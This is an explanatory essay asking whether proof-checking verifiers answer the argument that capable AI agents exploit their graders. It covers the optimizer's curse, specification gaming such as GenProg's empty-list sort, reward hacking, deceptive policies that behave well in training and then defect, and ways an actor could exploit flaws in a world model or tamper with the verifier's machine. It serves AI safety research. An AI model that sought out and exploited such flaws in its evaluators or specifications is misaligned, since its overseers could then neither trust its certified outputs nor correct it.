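# Do formally specified verifiers escape the argument that agents exploit their evaluators?

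## The evaluator-exploitation argument and how proof checking works

AI alignment studies how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. Many alignment designs split a system into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which evaluates them. The grader may be a person, a neural network that predicts a person's judgement, or an explicitly written mathematical function. The split is attractive because judging a plan looks easier than inventing one. If people can build a trustworthy grader, they can leave the inventing to a machine more capable than themselves.

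In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in two essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, that a common version of this design fails no matter how carefully the grader is built. Other researchers have proposed an unusual grader built around a proof checker, which is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows the rules of a fixed logic. An AI system would have to submit its plan with a proof that the plan meets a written requirement, and a plan without a valid proof would never run. Whether Turner's argument applies to a grader of this kind depends on what the argument assumes and on what a proof checker checks.

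### The argument against optimizing for a grader

Turner's running example is an AI whose designers want an enormous number of diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will yield, and they train an actor to propose plans that the grader rates highly. Alignment researchers call the search for a good grader "outer alignment" and the work of pointing the actor at high ratings "inner alignment". Suppose the inner part succeeds completely. The actor is then looking for

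$$p^* = \arg\max_p \text{Grader}(p),$$

the plan $p$, out of all the plans it could propose, for which the grader's output is highest. Diamonds enter this search only in so far as they affect the output. Turner's name for the arrangement is grader optimization, and the definition is narrow: the grader's output has to be the main or only quantity that the actor optimizes. Somebody who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but is after the fun.

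Turner and Baker do not number their steps. Set in order, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The actor's main goal is a high output from the grader.
2. The grader's output and the thing its designers care about are different quantities, and for some plans the output is far too high.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a rich space of long plans contains many that the grader badly overrates, even if they make up a tiny share of the whole.
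4. A capable actor can work out how the grader arrives at its ratings, and so can search for overrated plans deliberately.
5. Nobody will build a grader that withstands such a search.

The conclusion is that a capable actor of this kind will settle on a plan that exploits an error in the grader, and that people should not build agents this way.

The last premise is a forecast. Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident that they will not even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. Turner conceded that safe grading functions exist in the abstract, but claimed that people will not find them and that looking for them is a bad use of effort.

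Turner and Baker expect the same failure even when the goal is much simpler than human values, such as planting flowers, petting dogs, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe, provided that a superintelligent actor is searching over plans in the real world for the one with the best evaluation. They expect it with mathematical graders too. One of their examples is a function that models the consequences of a plan a hundred years ahead and counts the diamond crystals present at that time. The winning plan might arrange for diamonds to exist briefly on the day of the count, or produce something that fits the formula for a diamond but isn't one. The model might also be wrong about the plan's consequences.

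### Two children and a biased choice

Turner and Baker illustrate how the actor's goal affects its behaviour by imagining a mother who can install one of two motivations in her son, who is goofing off at school. Evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, while value-child cares about working hard and behaving well. At first the two act alike, because the easiest way to earn a good evaluation is to do the work.

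Evaluation-child then learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher. His mental model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that put him near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. Much later, when he can reason about her judgement in detail, he discovers that some absurd performance (odd symbols on a blackboard, his head at an angle of 63 degrees) makes his model of her return a rating of ten million. A good day used to score eight or nine, so by the standard of his own goal he has done extremely well.

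Value-child has no reason to look for such a performance, since scribbling on a blackboard is not schoolwork. Turner accepts that he can still rate a plan too highly. He might read some popular neuroscience, overestimate how much brain surgery would help his concentration, and ask a friend to operate. But value-child would prefer not to make such mistakes and will take some trouble to avoid them, whereas evaluation-child is looking for mistakes his mother will make.

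Some researchers answered that the comparison is too favorable to value-child. If a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards a system for producing them, the system may come to value pictures and pursue them with all its ability. This is a fair objection to Turner's preferred alternative, but it does less to defend grader optimization, which still needs an answer to the actor's search for errors to exploit. Another response, to the forecast about graders, is that a grader with errors may still be good enough if the particular actor facing it cannot exploit them. Proposals to use proof checkers are, in effect, attempts to build such a grader.

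The statistical part of the argument comes from outside AI. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision analysis, in which people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose a manager compares several projects, and the errors in the estimates average out to zero. The top project ranks first partly because it is good and usually also because its value was overestimated, so on average it will turn out worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler showed that selection alone causes this disappointment, even when the estimates are unbiased. Longer lists leave more room for an extreme error at the top.

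They also proposed a remedy. The manager starts with an expectation of how good projects usually are and lowers any estimate that is far above it, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimates are. Turner and Baker reply that this works only if the expectation and the judgement about noise have no large flaws, because a wide enough search will find those flaws too.

The curse operates in the manager's office even though nobody there is trying to mislead anybody. It gets much worse when an actor understands its grader, because the actor can go straight to the grader's largest errors. The curse therefore varies in severity. A researcher who compares three projects on a bad morning and underrates one of them loses little, while an agent that takes the maximum over every plan it can represent suffers the curse in full.

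Turner and Baker also object to grader optimization on grounds that would hold even if the grader usually won. It violates a design rule that alignment researchers call the non-adversarial principle, which says that no part of a system should search for ways to defeat the people who built it. Under grader optimization, the actor looks for plans that trick the grader while the grader tries to catch them, so the system spends computing power working against itself. The rule permits safeguards against unplanned failures, such as the containment building at a nuclear power station, but it forbids plans that rely on those safeguards.

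### What the argument leaves alone

Turner's claim is about what a trained agent is trying to achieve when it chooses a plan, not about the use of evaluations in training. For example, a trainer may give an agent a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond. The reward changes the agent, which may come to care about diamonds, or about something else that went along with them in training, but need not care about rewards.

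The claim concerns flaws in the grading rule, not an agent that breaks into the grader's computer and changes the score. The rule assigns too high a value to certain plans, and the actor exploits it by proposing one of them, so protecting the grader from tampering does not prevent this. The grader does not even have to exist physically. "How highly would Albert Einstein rate this plan after thinking about it for a while?" is a usable grading rule in Turner's sense, although Einstein is dead.

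Turner also agrees that a grader is safe when its designers simply list the plans they want, because it then contains nothing to fool. A correspondent gave the example of a rule that assigns a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one extremely specific way, and 0 to every other plan. An agent that maximizes this score will sit down and chew gum. Turner restated the argument as applying where people want the agent to find a plan that they could not have specified themselves and that does what they wanted. Most reasons for building a very capable planner fit that description.

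Turner and Baker also consider several fixes. One is to accept any plan that scores above a high threshold, but they expect many bad plans to clear it. Another is to make the grader smarter as the actor gets smarter, on the ground that evaluating a plan is easier than generating one. Turner and Baker deny that this holds once the generator knows how the evaluator works and shapes its plans to compromise it. Their denial is plausible for human judges and trained networks, but the relation between generating and evaluating is quite different for mathematical proofs.

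### Specifications, proofs and kernels

Formal verification means proving that a program, circuit or plan meets a stated requirement. Engineers more commonly test a program by running it on some inputs and looking at the outputs. A test suite for a sorting program might contain a thousand lists of numbers, while a proof can cover all of the infinitely many possible lists.

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. A formal specification is a statement in a precise logic of what the program must satisfy. Take a program $f$ that receives a list of numbers $x$ and returns another list, $f(x)$. The requirement "the output is in order" becomes

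$$\text{for every list } x \text{ and all positions } i < j \text{ in } f(x): \quad f(x)_i \le f(x)_j.$$

This means that for any input list, no number in the output is larger than a number that comes after it. The formula defines "in order" as comparisons between numbers, and whether they hold doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

In formal verification, a proof is a series of steps in a computer file, whereas in ordinary mathematics it is a piece of writing that convinces other mathematicians. Each step either is an axiom, which the logic takes as given, or follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. A typical rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A program can check a use of this rule by comparing symbols, whatever A and B are about. It checks that one earlier line has the form "if A then B" and that another consists of the same A.

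Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a widely used system for writing and checking such proofs. Its logic has a somewhat different form, in which every expression has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a theorem, Lean computes the type of the supposed proof and compares it with the statement the user claims to have proved. If the two agree under the rules of the logic, Lean accepts the theorem.

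Lean's kernel makes this comparison. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery for constructing expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. The much larger body of software around it includes notation, editor support, and "tactics", which are procedures that help to find proofs. A tactic can be long, badly written or full of errors without endangering the result, because it must produce a proof in the kernel's own language, which the kernel then checks from scratch. The guide quotes Adam Chlipala, who calls this principle the "de Bruijn criterion". To believe a proof, one can rely on the small checker alone and ignore possible bugs in the search for the proof. An AI system can take the tactic's place, and the kernel checks its proof in the same way. An error in the kernel itself would void the guarantee,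 which is the reason for keeping the kernel small.

Because the checker is small, other people can also reimplement it. According to the guide, this takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of a dedicated amateur. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one, which is written in C++. The new checker is written in Lean itself, runs 20 to 50 per cent slower, and can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. If two checkers of the same logic disagree about a proof, at least one of them is incorrect, whereas two human graders may well disagree about a business plan without either making a mistake.

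Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one is not. For example, to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, a person has to try candidates, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Someone looking for a proof must choose at every step among many rules and many earlier statements to apply them to, and may have to invent an intermediate result that the theorem doesn't mention. The number of possible routes multiplies with each step. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether a proof exists. The checker makes none of these choices because the proof already gives every step, so a longer proof takes more time to check but requires no more insight.

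This gap between finding and checking a proof does not depend on the finder's good faith. A human judge may accept a false step because it sounds reasonable or the surrounding text is impressive, and an actor that understands the judge can write to exploit this. A kernel compares expressions, so persuasive writing does not affect its result.

### A valid proof and a useless program

The kernel's acceptance of a proof establishes that the statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. Lean's developers tell users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only the proof's validity.

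A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies the sorting specification, "the output is in order". The proof is very short because the formula constrains every pair of positions in the output, and an empty list has no pairs. A correct checker will rightly accept this proof, since the program meets the specification for every possible input, even though it throws away all of the user's data.

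GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolution, once found this solution. It generates variants of a program and favours those that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes an evaluation in which MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. The evaluation used tests rather than proofs, but requiring a proof of the same property would not have helped, because an empty list is always in order. The result required no intention to deceive, since the search kept whatever scored well.

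This specification is easy to fix by adding the condition that $f(x)$ must contain exactly the numbers in $x$, each as many times as it occurs there. That condition alone would also be too weak, because a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. With both conditions, the only acceptable output for the input 3, 1, 3 is 1, 3, 3, and the formula matches what people mean by sorting.

But the loophole was easy to fix, because everyone knows what sorting is and an empty list is conspicuous. The people who ran GenProg could spot the loophole in the output and close it, having wasted only a run. Errors are harder to spot in a plan for action in the world. Its specification has to describe acceptable consequences, which it can do only through a world model, a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes. The proof then shows that the plan meets the specification if the world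 behaves as the model describes, and a mistake in the specification or the model may come to light only after somebody has carried out the plan. The question is therefore whether requiring machine-checked proof removes the errors that a capable actor could exploit, or leaves them in the specification and the world model, where the actor can still search for them.

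## Which premises an exact verifier removes

In Turner's argument, a grader can misjudge a plan. A proof checker is an exact evaluator, meaning that a fixed definition determines its verdict on every proof, with no training on examples of good and bad proofs. Changing the grader doesn't affect the premise about the actor's goal. The remaining premises concern the grader's errors, and whether a proof checker removes them depends on what counts as an error.

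Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated the two essays with Turner at length, asked what such errors are relative to. If an agent has no standard beyond its grader's output, that output cannot be wrong by the agent's own standard. A plan can be overrated only relative to something outside the agent, usually what its builders wanted. A proof checker's output can be compared with the specification or with what people intended when they wrote it. A sound checker accepts only proofs that meet the specification, but it cannot test whether the specification matches what people intended.

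### How errors grow with the number of plans

Take the premise that a rich space of plans contains many that the grader badly overrates. Suppose a learned grader's rating of each plan is the plan's real value plus an independent error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Among $n$ plans, the largest error then averages

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le n} \varepsilon_i\Big] = m_n\, s \;\le\; s\sqrt{2 \ln n},$$

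where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error on plan $i$ and $m_n$ is the average largest value in $n$ draws from a bell curve of standard deviation 1. For a thousand plans $m_n$ is about 3.2, and for a million about 4.9.

The winning plan may not have the largest error, because a plan's score also depends on its real value. If real values also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation $v$, the winner's average error is $m_n s^2/\sqrt{s^2+v^2}$. When $v$ equals $s$, the average error is 2.3$s$ for a thousand plans and 3.4$s$ for a million.

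In this model, a thousandfold increase in search raises the largest error by only half, and the winner's real value also rises. If every grader erred like this, the optimizer's curse would be tolerable, and Smith and Winkler's correction would address much of it. Turner's forecast relies on far larger errors, such as the rating of ten million for evaluation-child's blackboard performance, which no reasonable normal distribution would produce.

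Suppose instead that one plan in a million gets such an absurd rating. Such a plan wins whenever it turns up, and the chance that at least one turns up among $n$ random plans is $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$.

| Plans searched | Average largest error, if errors are normal | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million absurd rating | Invalid proofs that a sound checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2$s$ | 0.1% | 0 |
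| 1,000,000 | 4.9$s$ | 63% | 0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1$s$ | virtually 100% | 0 |

The last column stays at zero however long the table gets. A long list of plans does harm by giving a grader more chances to make errors, and a sound checker makes no errors of this kind. The soundness of the program is an assumption, and a bug in the kernel would make it false.

The 2026 lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* includes a toy prover that the reader can query. It finds a proof that if P implies Q, and Q implies R, then P implies R. For Peirce's law, "if (P implies Q) implies P, then P", it reports that no proof exists. The law holds in classical logic but has no proof in the constructive logic that the prover uses. A student who cannot solve a homework problem can still write something that a tired marker might accept, but no attempt to prove Peirce's law can succeed in this system.

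### What an actor gains by understanding the grader

Turner also assumes that a capable actor can work out how its grader arrives at ratings. This is a reasonable worry for learned graders. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, considers alignment schemes in which one learned system helps to train or check another, and separately rates the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. Reinforcement learning on a learned model of human judgement gets "medium" for ability, "high" for incentive and "high" for overall risk. Imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations, gets the same rating for ability but a low one for incentive, and its overall risk is low or medium. The ratings are openly subjective, but the distinction between ability and incentive is useful because a proof checker reduces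 the actor's ability to exploit the grader, but not its incentive.

An actor that reads every line of a proof checker's source code learns which proofs are valid, and the obvious use for this knowledge is to write valid proofs. As evaluation-child came to understand his mother better, her ratings diverged from the quality of his schoolwork. Studying a sound kernel can't cause a similar divergence, because the kernel accepts exactly the valid proofs. This also weakens Turner's objection that designers waste effort hardening the grader against everything their own actor might devise. A kernel's designers have to get a fixed set of rules right, and the kernel then checks a hostile proof like any other.

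The remaining premise is that nobody will build a grader able to withstand the search. Turner's 95% forecast concerned graders that people *train*, so its wording does not cover a proof checker. An exchange with Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about alignment, shows that Turner did not rule one out. They were discussing a grader made of enhanced humans who think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan will yield. Dai said he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully upgrading himself and his AI helpers before looking at the plan, and would return an error code instead of a rating if he was still unsure that he could evaluate it safely. Turner answered that the actor would hack this evaluator too, unless the whole procedure amounted to a perfectly robust mathematical function from plans to grades.

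A proof checker comes close to Turner's exception, and it has a version of Dai's error code, since it rejects any plan without a valid proof. But Turner's exception requires a function that grades plans, and a proof checker only checks proofs. Connecting proofs to plans requires a specification and a world model, and the checker's robustness does not extend to either.

### The diamond counter with a proof attached

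The 5,000-year panel comes from a table in which Turner and Baker pair three ways of evaluating plans with a plan that would defeat each. The plan that defeats the panel is a long sequence of actions that impairs every member's thinking, so that they stop early and write down a huge number. Another evaluator in the table rates a plan by how strongly its predicted future activates the AI's own human-like concept of a diamond. The plan that defeats it produces objects that activate the concept extremely strongly without being much like diamonds. An exact verifier prevents both exploits, provided that its specification doesn't refer to a person's opinion or a network's activations.

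The remaining evaluator is the hand-written function that counts diamond crystals a hundred years ahead. Suppose its designers now demand a machine-checked proof with every plan $p$. The theorem to prove is

$$\text{Count}_D\big(M(p),\, T\big) \ge N,$$

where $M(p)$ is the future that the world model $M$ assigns to the plan, $T$ is the date of the count, $D$ is the formula for what qualifies as a diamond, and $N$ is the number of diamonds required.

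The theorem remains true under all three failures that Turner and Baker expected of the counter. Diamonds that exist only briefly still count on date $T$. Fake diamonds count too if they fit the formula $D$, since that is how the theorem defines a diamond. The theorem is also about the model $M$, so it holds even if $M$ is mistaken. The actor can therefore attach a valid proof to each exploit, and a flawless kernel will accept the proof.

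The diamond counter is a mathematical function, so it was already exact before anybody asked for proofs. A proof only certifies that somebody evaluated it correctly. Turner's argument therefore never depended on the grader being a fuzzy neural network, and exactness alone cannot refute it. The earlier error calculation also still applies, now to the model's predictions of diamond yield. If those predictions have normal errors with standard deviation $s$, an actor that searches a million plans for the highest *proved* yield faces the same 4.9$s$ overestimate as before, and the proof certifies the inflated figure.

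Exact graders have failed in programming. A test suite is exact and untrained, since a program's output either matches the expected one or does not, but GenProg satisfied its tests by returning an empty list. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a well-documented problem of reward hacking in coding environments, in which frontier models meet a proxy objective in ways their developers did not want. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a model as cheating on a test if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no explicit rule, because an unintended solution can mean the test does not measure what the evaluators think it does. By that definition, a model that submits a valid proof can still be cheating if the proof violates the evaluator's intent.

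Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner was really objecting to *simple* graders, which nobody ever updates, which cannot factor in how "sketchy" a plan seems, and which face an enormous space of possibilities. Turner later attributed much of their disagreement to unclear writing and narrowed the definition of grader optimization. Byrnes's description of simple graders fits a fixed formal specification very well, so his defence of more flexible graders offers little support for a proof checker. Because a proof checker's kernel checks nothing outside the formula, it resists persuasion but will also pass a plan that any sensible person would find alarming. People can revise the specification between plans, but only after someone has noticed what is wrong with it.

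### Turner and davidad on the scoring function

Turner put this objection directly to a proponent of formal methods in December 2022. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, had split the alignment problem into two tasks. One is to define a function $J$ that scores a policy $\pi$, where a policy is a complete rule for what a system does in every situation. The other is to find a policy whose score is close to the best possible. The link between them is an implication that has to hold for every policy:

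$$\big|J(\pi) - \max_{\pi^*} J(\pi^*)\big| < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ safely reduces existential risk}.$$

In words, people would be safe using any policy that scores within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. davidad wanted to prove that a policy is near-optimal, for example by model checking, which examines a system's possible behaviours within a mathematical model of it. Such a proof requires $J$ to be formally well defined, so $J$ has to contain a formal world model.

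Computing $J$ would be extremely hard, and davidad expected learned heuristics to help, provided they could speed up the calculation without introducing errors. Computer scientists call a procedure with this property a Las Vegas algorithm. It may run for a long time but never returns a wrong answer, unlike a Monte Carlo algorithm, which finishes on schedule but is sometimes wrong. The AI's role in davidad's scheme resembles that of a tactic in Lean.

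Erik Jenner, a safety researcher, asked whether $J$ would have to detect deceptive policies, which behave well during training while waiting to do something else. davidad thought it would not, because $J$ scores a policy on every trajectory, including those that never come up in training, and a deceptive policy that is bad must do something bad on at least one trajectory. So $J$ only has to recognise bad events. Turner replied that there almost certainly exist policies that exploit $J$ by doing bad things while scoring well on it. davidad agreed that this is true of most choices of $J$, but classed any such policy as an outer alignment problem, meaning a fault in what $J$ measures.

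Classifying each exploit as an outer alignment problem does little to answer Turner's forecast, which was already that the search for a good enough grader will fail. Someone who classifies exploits this way agrees with Turner about where the failure would occur and mostly just renames it. A participant in the discussion of another essay, *formal inner alignment prospectus*, made a similar argument. If people could say fully what they want, the true optimum of a search for it would be aligned, so harmful agents at the optimum are a sign that people have specified the wrong thing. That may well be correct, but it doesn't make the right specification any easier to find.

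The reply does answer part of the argument, however. Under davidad's scheme, an exploit can no longer come from a difference between $J$ and an approximation of $J$, or from a situation that training missed. It can still come from an error in a written definition, but people can inspect that definition before anything runs. $J$ also has to do less than the grader in Turner's diamond-maximizer example. On davidad's view, people only need to discover concepts that reliably pick out "at least the worst stuff" within a formal world model, because a function that recognises catastrophes does not have to rank all the ways a plan might go well.

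According to Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, researchers have failed to find robust grading methods for goals as different as producing diamonds, protecting humans and moving strawberries onto plates. Turner infers that much of the difficulty of robust grading is the same for every goal, however simple. If so, restricting $J$ to the worst outcomes might make grading only slightly easier. But every goal on the list is a physical outcome, so we can't tell from these failures whether the difficulty comes from grading in general or from grading events in the physical world.

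Jenner's doubts concerned the physical world. $J$ might describe the environment well enough for most purposes but differ from reality in a way that a policy could detect. The policy would then behave well in the environment $J$ describes and destroy the world once deployed. Jenner thought that defining the environment robustly enough to rule this out was hopelessly intractable. davidad accepted that the vulnerability exists but argued that the model's distance from reality limits the damage.

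### Solutions that nobody could have specified

Turner's concession about the chewing-gum rule, which lists its one approved plan, also helps identify the drawback. Turner claimed that such a list stops being safe once people try to verify good outcomes they could not have brought about themselves.

Mathematics is a counterexample to the claim as a general statement about verification. AxiomProver, a system from the AI company Axiom Math, takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that in some cases the company gave it an open research problem and had a complete machine-verified proof about 24 hours later. By May 2026 five leading journals had accepted its proofs, together with articles by human mathematicians. Nobody can list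 a proof of an open problem in advance, but Lean's kernel can still check one once it is found, and getting a false proof past it is no easier than with a textbook exercise.

A safe grader does not have to be a list of plans that somebody has already thought of. In the earlier factoring example, the rule "any two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051" accepts 83 × 97 without listing it. The same kind of rule works equally well for a number hundreds of digits long whose factors nobody knows. It accepts correct answers that its author never thought of and rejects every wrong one.

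Turner's most careful wording survives the test, because it was a guess about agents "operating in reality" and choosing among plans there, which a search for proofs doesn't involve. But the mathematical case changes the explanation. Turner's remark suggests that verification becomes unsafe when people couldn't have produced the solution, yet AxiomProver's proofs are solutions of that kind and checking them is safe. The difference lies in what still has to happen after the verifier accepts a solution. Someone who wants a proof of a given formal statement has it as soon as the kernel accepts one. At that point, someone who wants diamonds has only a theorem about a model, and still needs carbon atoms to behave as the model predicts. Even in mathematics, the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which AxiomProver itself wrote when it translated the problem.

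Some practical tasks are closer to mathematics than to diamonds. A school might want a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once and no room holds two groups. Nobody can foresee which timetable a solver will find, but the requirements are complete enough to check on paper, and the only world model involved is a list of teachers and rooms. Turner similarly allows that adversarial plans should be "pretty tame" when an agent has few possible actions. But he thinks that actions as rich as three paragraphs of English would let a smart agent find seriously adversarial plans.

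### An agent that wants only to pass

Suppose the specification is good enough that every plan with a valid proof is acceptable. An agent that cares only about passing will pick one of these plans, so its choice will be acceptable. The choice of an agent that hated its builders would be acceptable too. Turner's premise about the actor's goal can then be true without leading to his conclusion, as it can for an agent that maximizes the chewing-gum rule.

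But the assumption has to cover everything the agent does, including what it does while it searches. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, which sounds safe to her. Bob asks what happens if her team gets the goal system wrong and the AI starts to want something else. The design's safety depends on her ability to give the AI a stable goal of only answering questions, which is hard to formalize. The dialogue ends with a machine that deals only with what is provable from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics. Bob's worry applies to any system that searches for proofs, because the system runs on a real computer, perhaps for days, before it submits anything, and the checker examines only what it submits. An agent that wanted a particular signal to appear on a particular machine might prefer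 to interfere with the machine. Turner sets such tampering aside as a separate problem, and a proof about the submitted plan does not prevent it.

An agent's motive also matters when some passing plans are bad. A checker that only passes or refuses plans works like the high threshold that Turner and Baker expected many bad plans to clear. It treats all passing plans as equal, so the choice among them depends on something other than its verdict. If one passing plan in a million is harmful, an agent that picks passing plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of choosing a harmful one at least once in a thousand jobs. An agent that wants to do harm and can find such a plan can submit it on the first job.

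An indifferent agent may be much worse than the random one, since it has no reason to sample evenly. It will tend to submit whatever is easiest to find and prove, which for the specification "the output is in order" was the empty list. Even uniform sampling by an agent with no hostile intent can favour loopholes, by a counting argument that Turner and Baker apply to plans for persuading a grader. Suppose each step of a plan has ten options. If a loophole needs ten fewer specific steps than the honest solution, it leaves ten more steps free, so $10^{10}$ times as many plans contain it. This figure assumes that the free steps cannot invalidate the proof, and it would be lower for a specification that constrains the whole plan.

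Turner would replace the agent that wants to pass with one that wants the diamonds. Shah doubted that this removes the difficulty. An agent that does value diamonds might discover a cheaper process that leaves a few impurities in the stones. With fleets of factories, even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is worth a great deal, so the agent has good reason to ask how impure a stone may be and still count as a diamond. Its trainers could have settled that question badly when they instilled the value, just as whoever wrote the specification could have settled it badly in $D$. Turner's answer is that such an agent, like value-child, would try to avoid these mistakes. This helps when the specification has holes, because the agent would not exploit them or would point them out.

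But people turn to proof checkers largely because they cannot tell which kind of agent they have. Dai compared the grader to charitable funders, who receive proposals from applicants with all sorts of motives and respond by making their evaluation harder to exploit instead of giving up on it. Turner replied that funders have to take applicants as they find them, but someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who care only about the funders' approval. That is good advice for designers who can choose their system's motives, but those who cannot verify its motives are in the funders' position. They need a specification that no disastrous plan can satisfy, even when the agent is looking for one.

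## Setting up an agent that must prove its actions safe

The scheme that David Dalrymple (davidad) defended against Turner in 2022 has grown into a family of designs with a common outline, named in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The designs assume nothing about the planning AI's motives. It may be a black box, and it may even be hostile, but none of its output takes effect until a verifier has approved it.

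Imagine an AI that schedules a country's power stations. The procedure would run roughly like this:

1. People choose a world model. For the grid, it describes how demand, weather, generators and power lines behave, and what a given schedule would do to them.
2. People write a safety specification in terms of that model, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
3. An untrusted AI proposes a schedule and attaches a certificate, which is a proof or other data that lets a simple program confirm that the schedule meets the specification.
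4. A proof checker examines the certificate.
5. If the certificate is valid, the schedule goes into operation. If it is invalid or late, the system falls back on a default that people already have reason to think safe.

In the formal version, a world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. One distribution is enough for a fair die. A set is useful when nobody knows the odds, and the guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in it. A safety specification $\psi$ gives each policy $\pi$ a value between 0 and 1 relative to the model, and the verifier $V_\psi$ calculates that value or puts bounds on it. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if

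$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq G,$$

where $G$ is the range of values that people have decided to permit.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification:

$$\Pr\big[\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_v(\text{AI in control}) \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{Harmed}_v(\text{AI does nothing})\big] < 10^{-4}.$$

In words, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been fine if it had done nothing. Someone still has to define "harmed", which is itself a large problem.

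The last step of the procedure, switching off, is not always safe. A self-driving car, for example, can't shut down its controller on a motorway. Dalrymple therefore proposes a simple backup controller whose only job is to bring the system to a safe state. Before each action, the verifier must certify that the backup will very probably still be able to do this after the action. If the verifier can't certify the next action or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the previous certificate has already established that it can very probably recover. If the system starts in a recoverable state, the same reasoning applies to each action in turn, so engineers can verify the whole arrangement by induction.

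Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that compare incoming data with the world model while the system runs, and trigger the fallback when the two disagree.

### How much rigour each part has

"Guaranteed safe" covers a wide range of designs. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component separately by how much safety it would provide if it were successfully built.

| Component | Low on the scale | Middle | High on the scale |
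|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of a pool of human judges | 4: logic at the top, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want |
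| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc testing | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. A formal proof meets level 9, and level 10 also requires that people can read and understand the proof.

The table omits Level 5 for the world model, which is to have no world model and prove that the specification holds in every possible world. The sorting specification can be proved this way, because whether a list is in order doesn't depend on anything outside the list. Physical safety almost never can, because it depends on facts about the world, as when the grid determines whether a schedule causes a blackout.

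The separate scales matter for Turner's argument because the design escapes it only to the extent that its weakest component does, and a perfect verifier can still depend on a learned grader. In a level 4 specification, for example, a neural network may classify which physical states count as "a person in distress", and an actor that understands the network can look for plans that harm people in ways the network doesn't detect.

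### Is proof the only adequate protection?

The year before, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems*, which was to build proof checking into hardware so that a chip runs only programs that carry a valid proof that they comply with its rules. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory synthesize it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, data centre, DNA synthesizer and drones would each operate only with a proof of safety. An AI may write the programs and proofs, but people must write the checker. That is a small task, since one checker for Metamath, another formal proof system, is only 300 lines of Python.

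They argue that only proof is enough against a superintelligent adversary. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which establishes that any statement true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently capable malicious AI may well find it.

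A system could be safe without a written proof, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore think explicit proofs are worth great inconvenience and expense. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when world output is about $105 trillion a year.

The step from Gödel holds for a finite machine that somebody has described completely. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, not that it is short enough for anyone to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence of a flaw. A DNA synthesizer in a building full of people is not such a machine, and an attacker can use anything missing from its description because the proof doesn't cover it.

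The point about manipulation is stronger and gives a good reason to prefer a certificate to an AI's assurances, but I do not see how it justifies "only".

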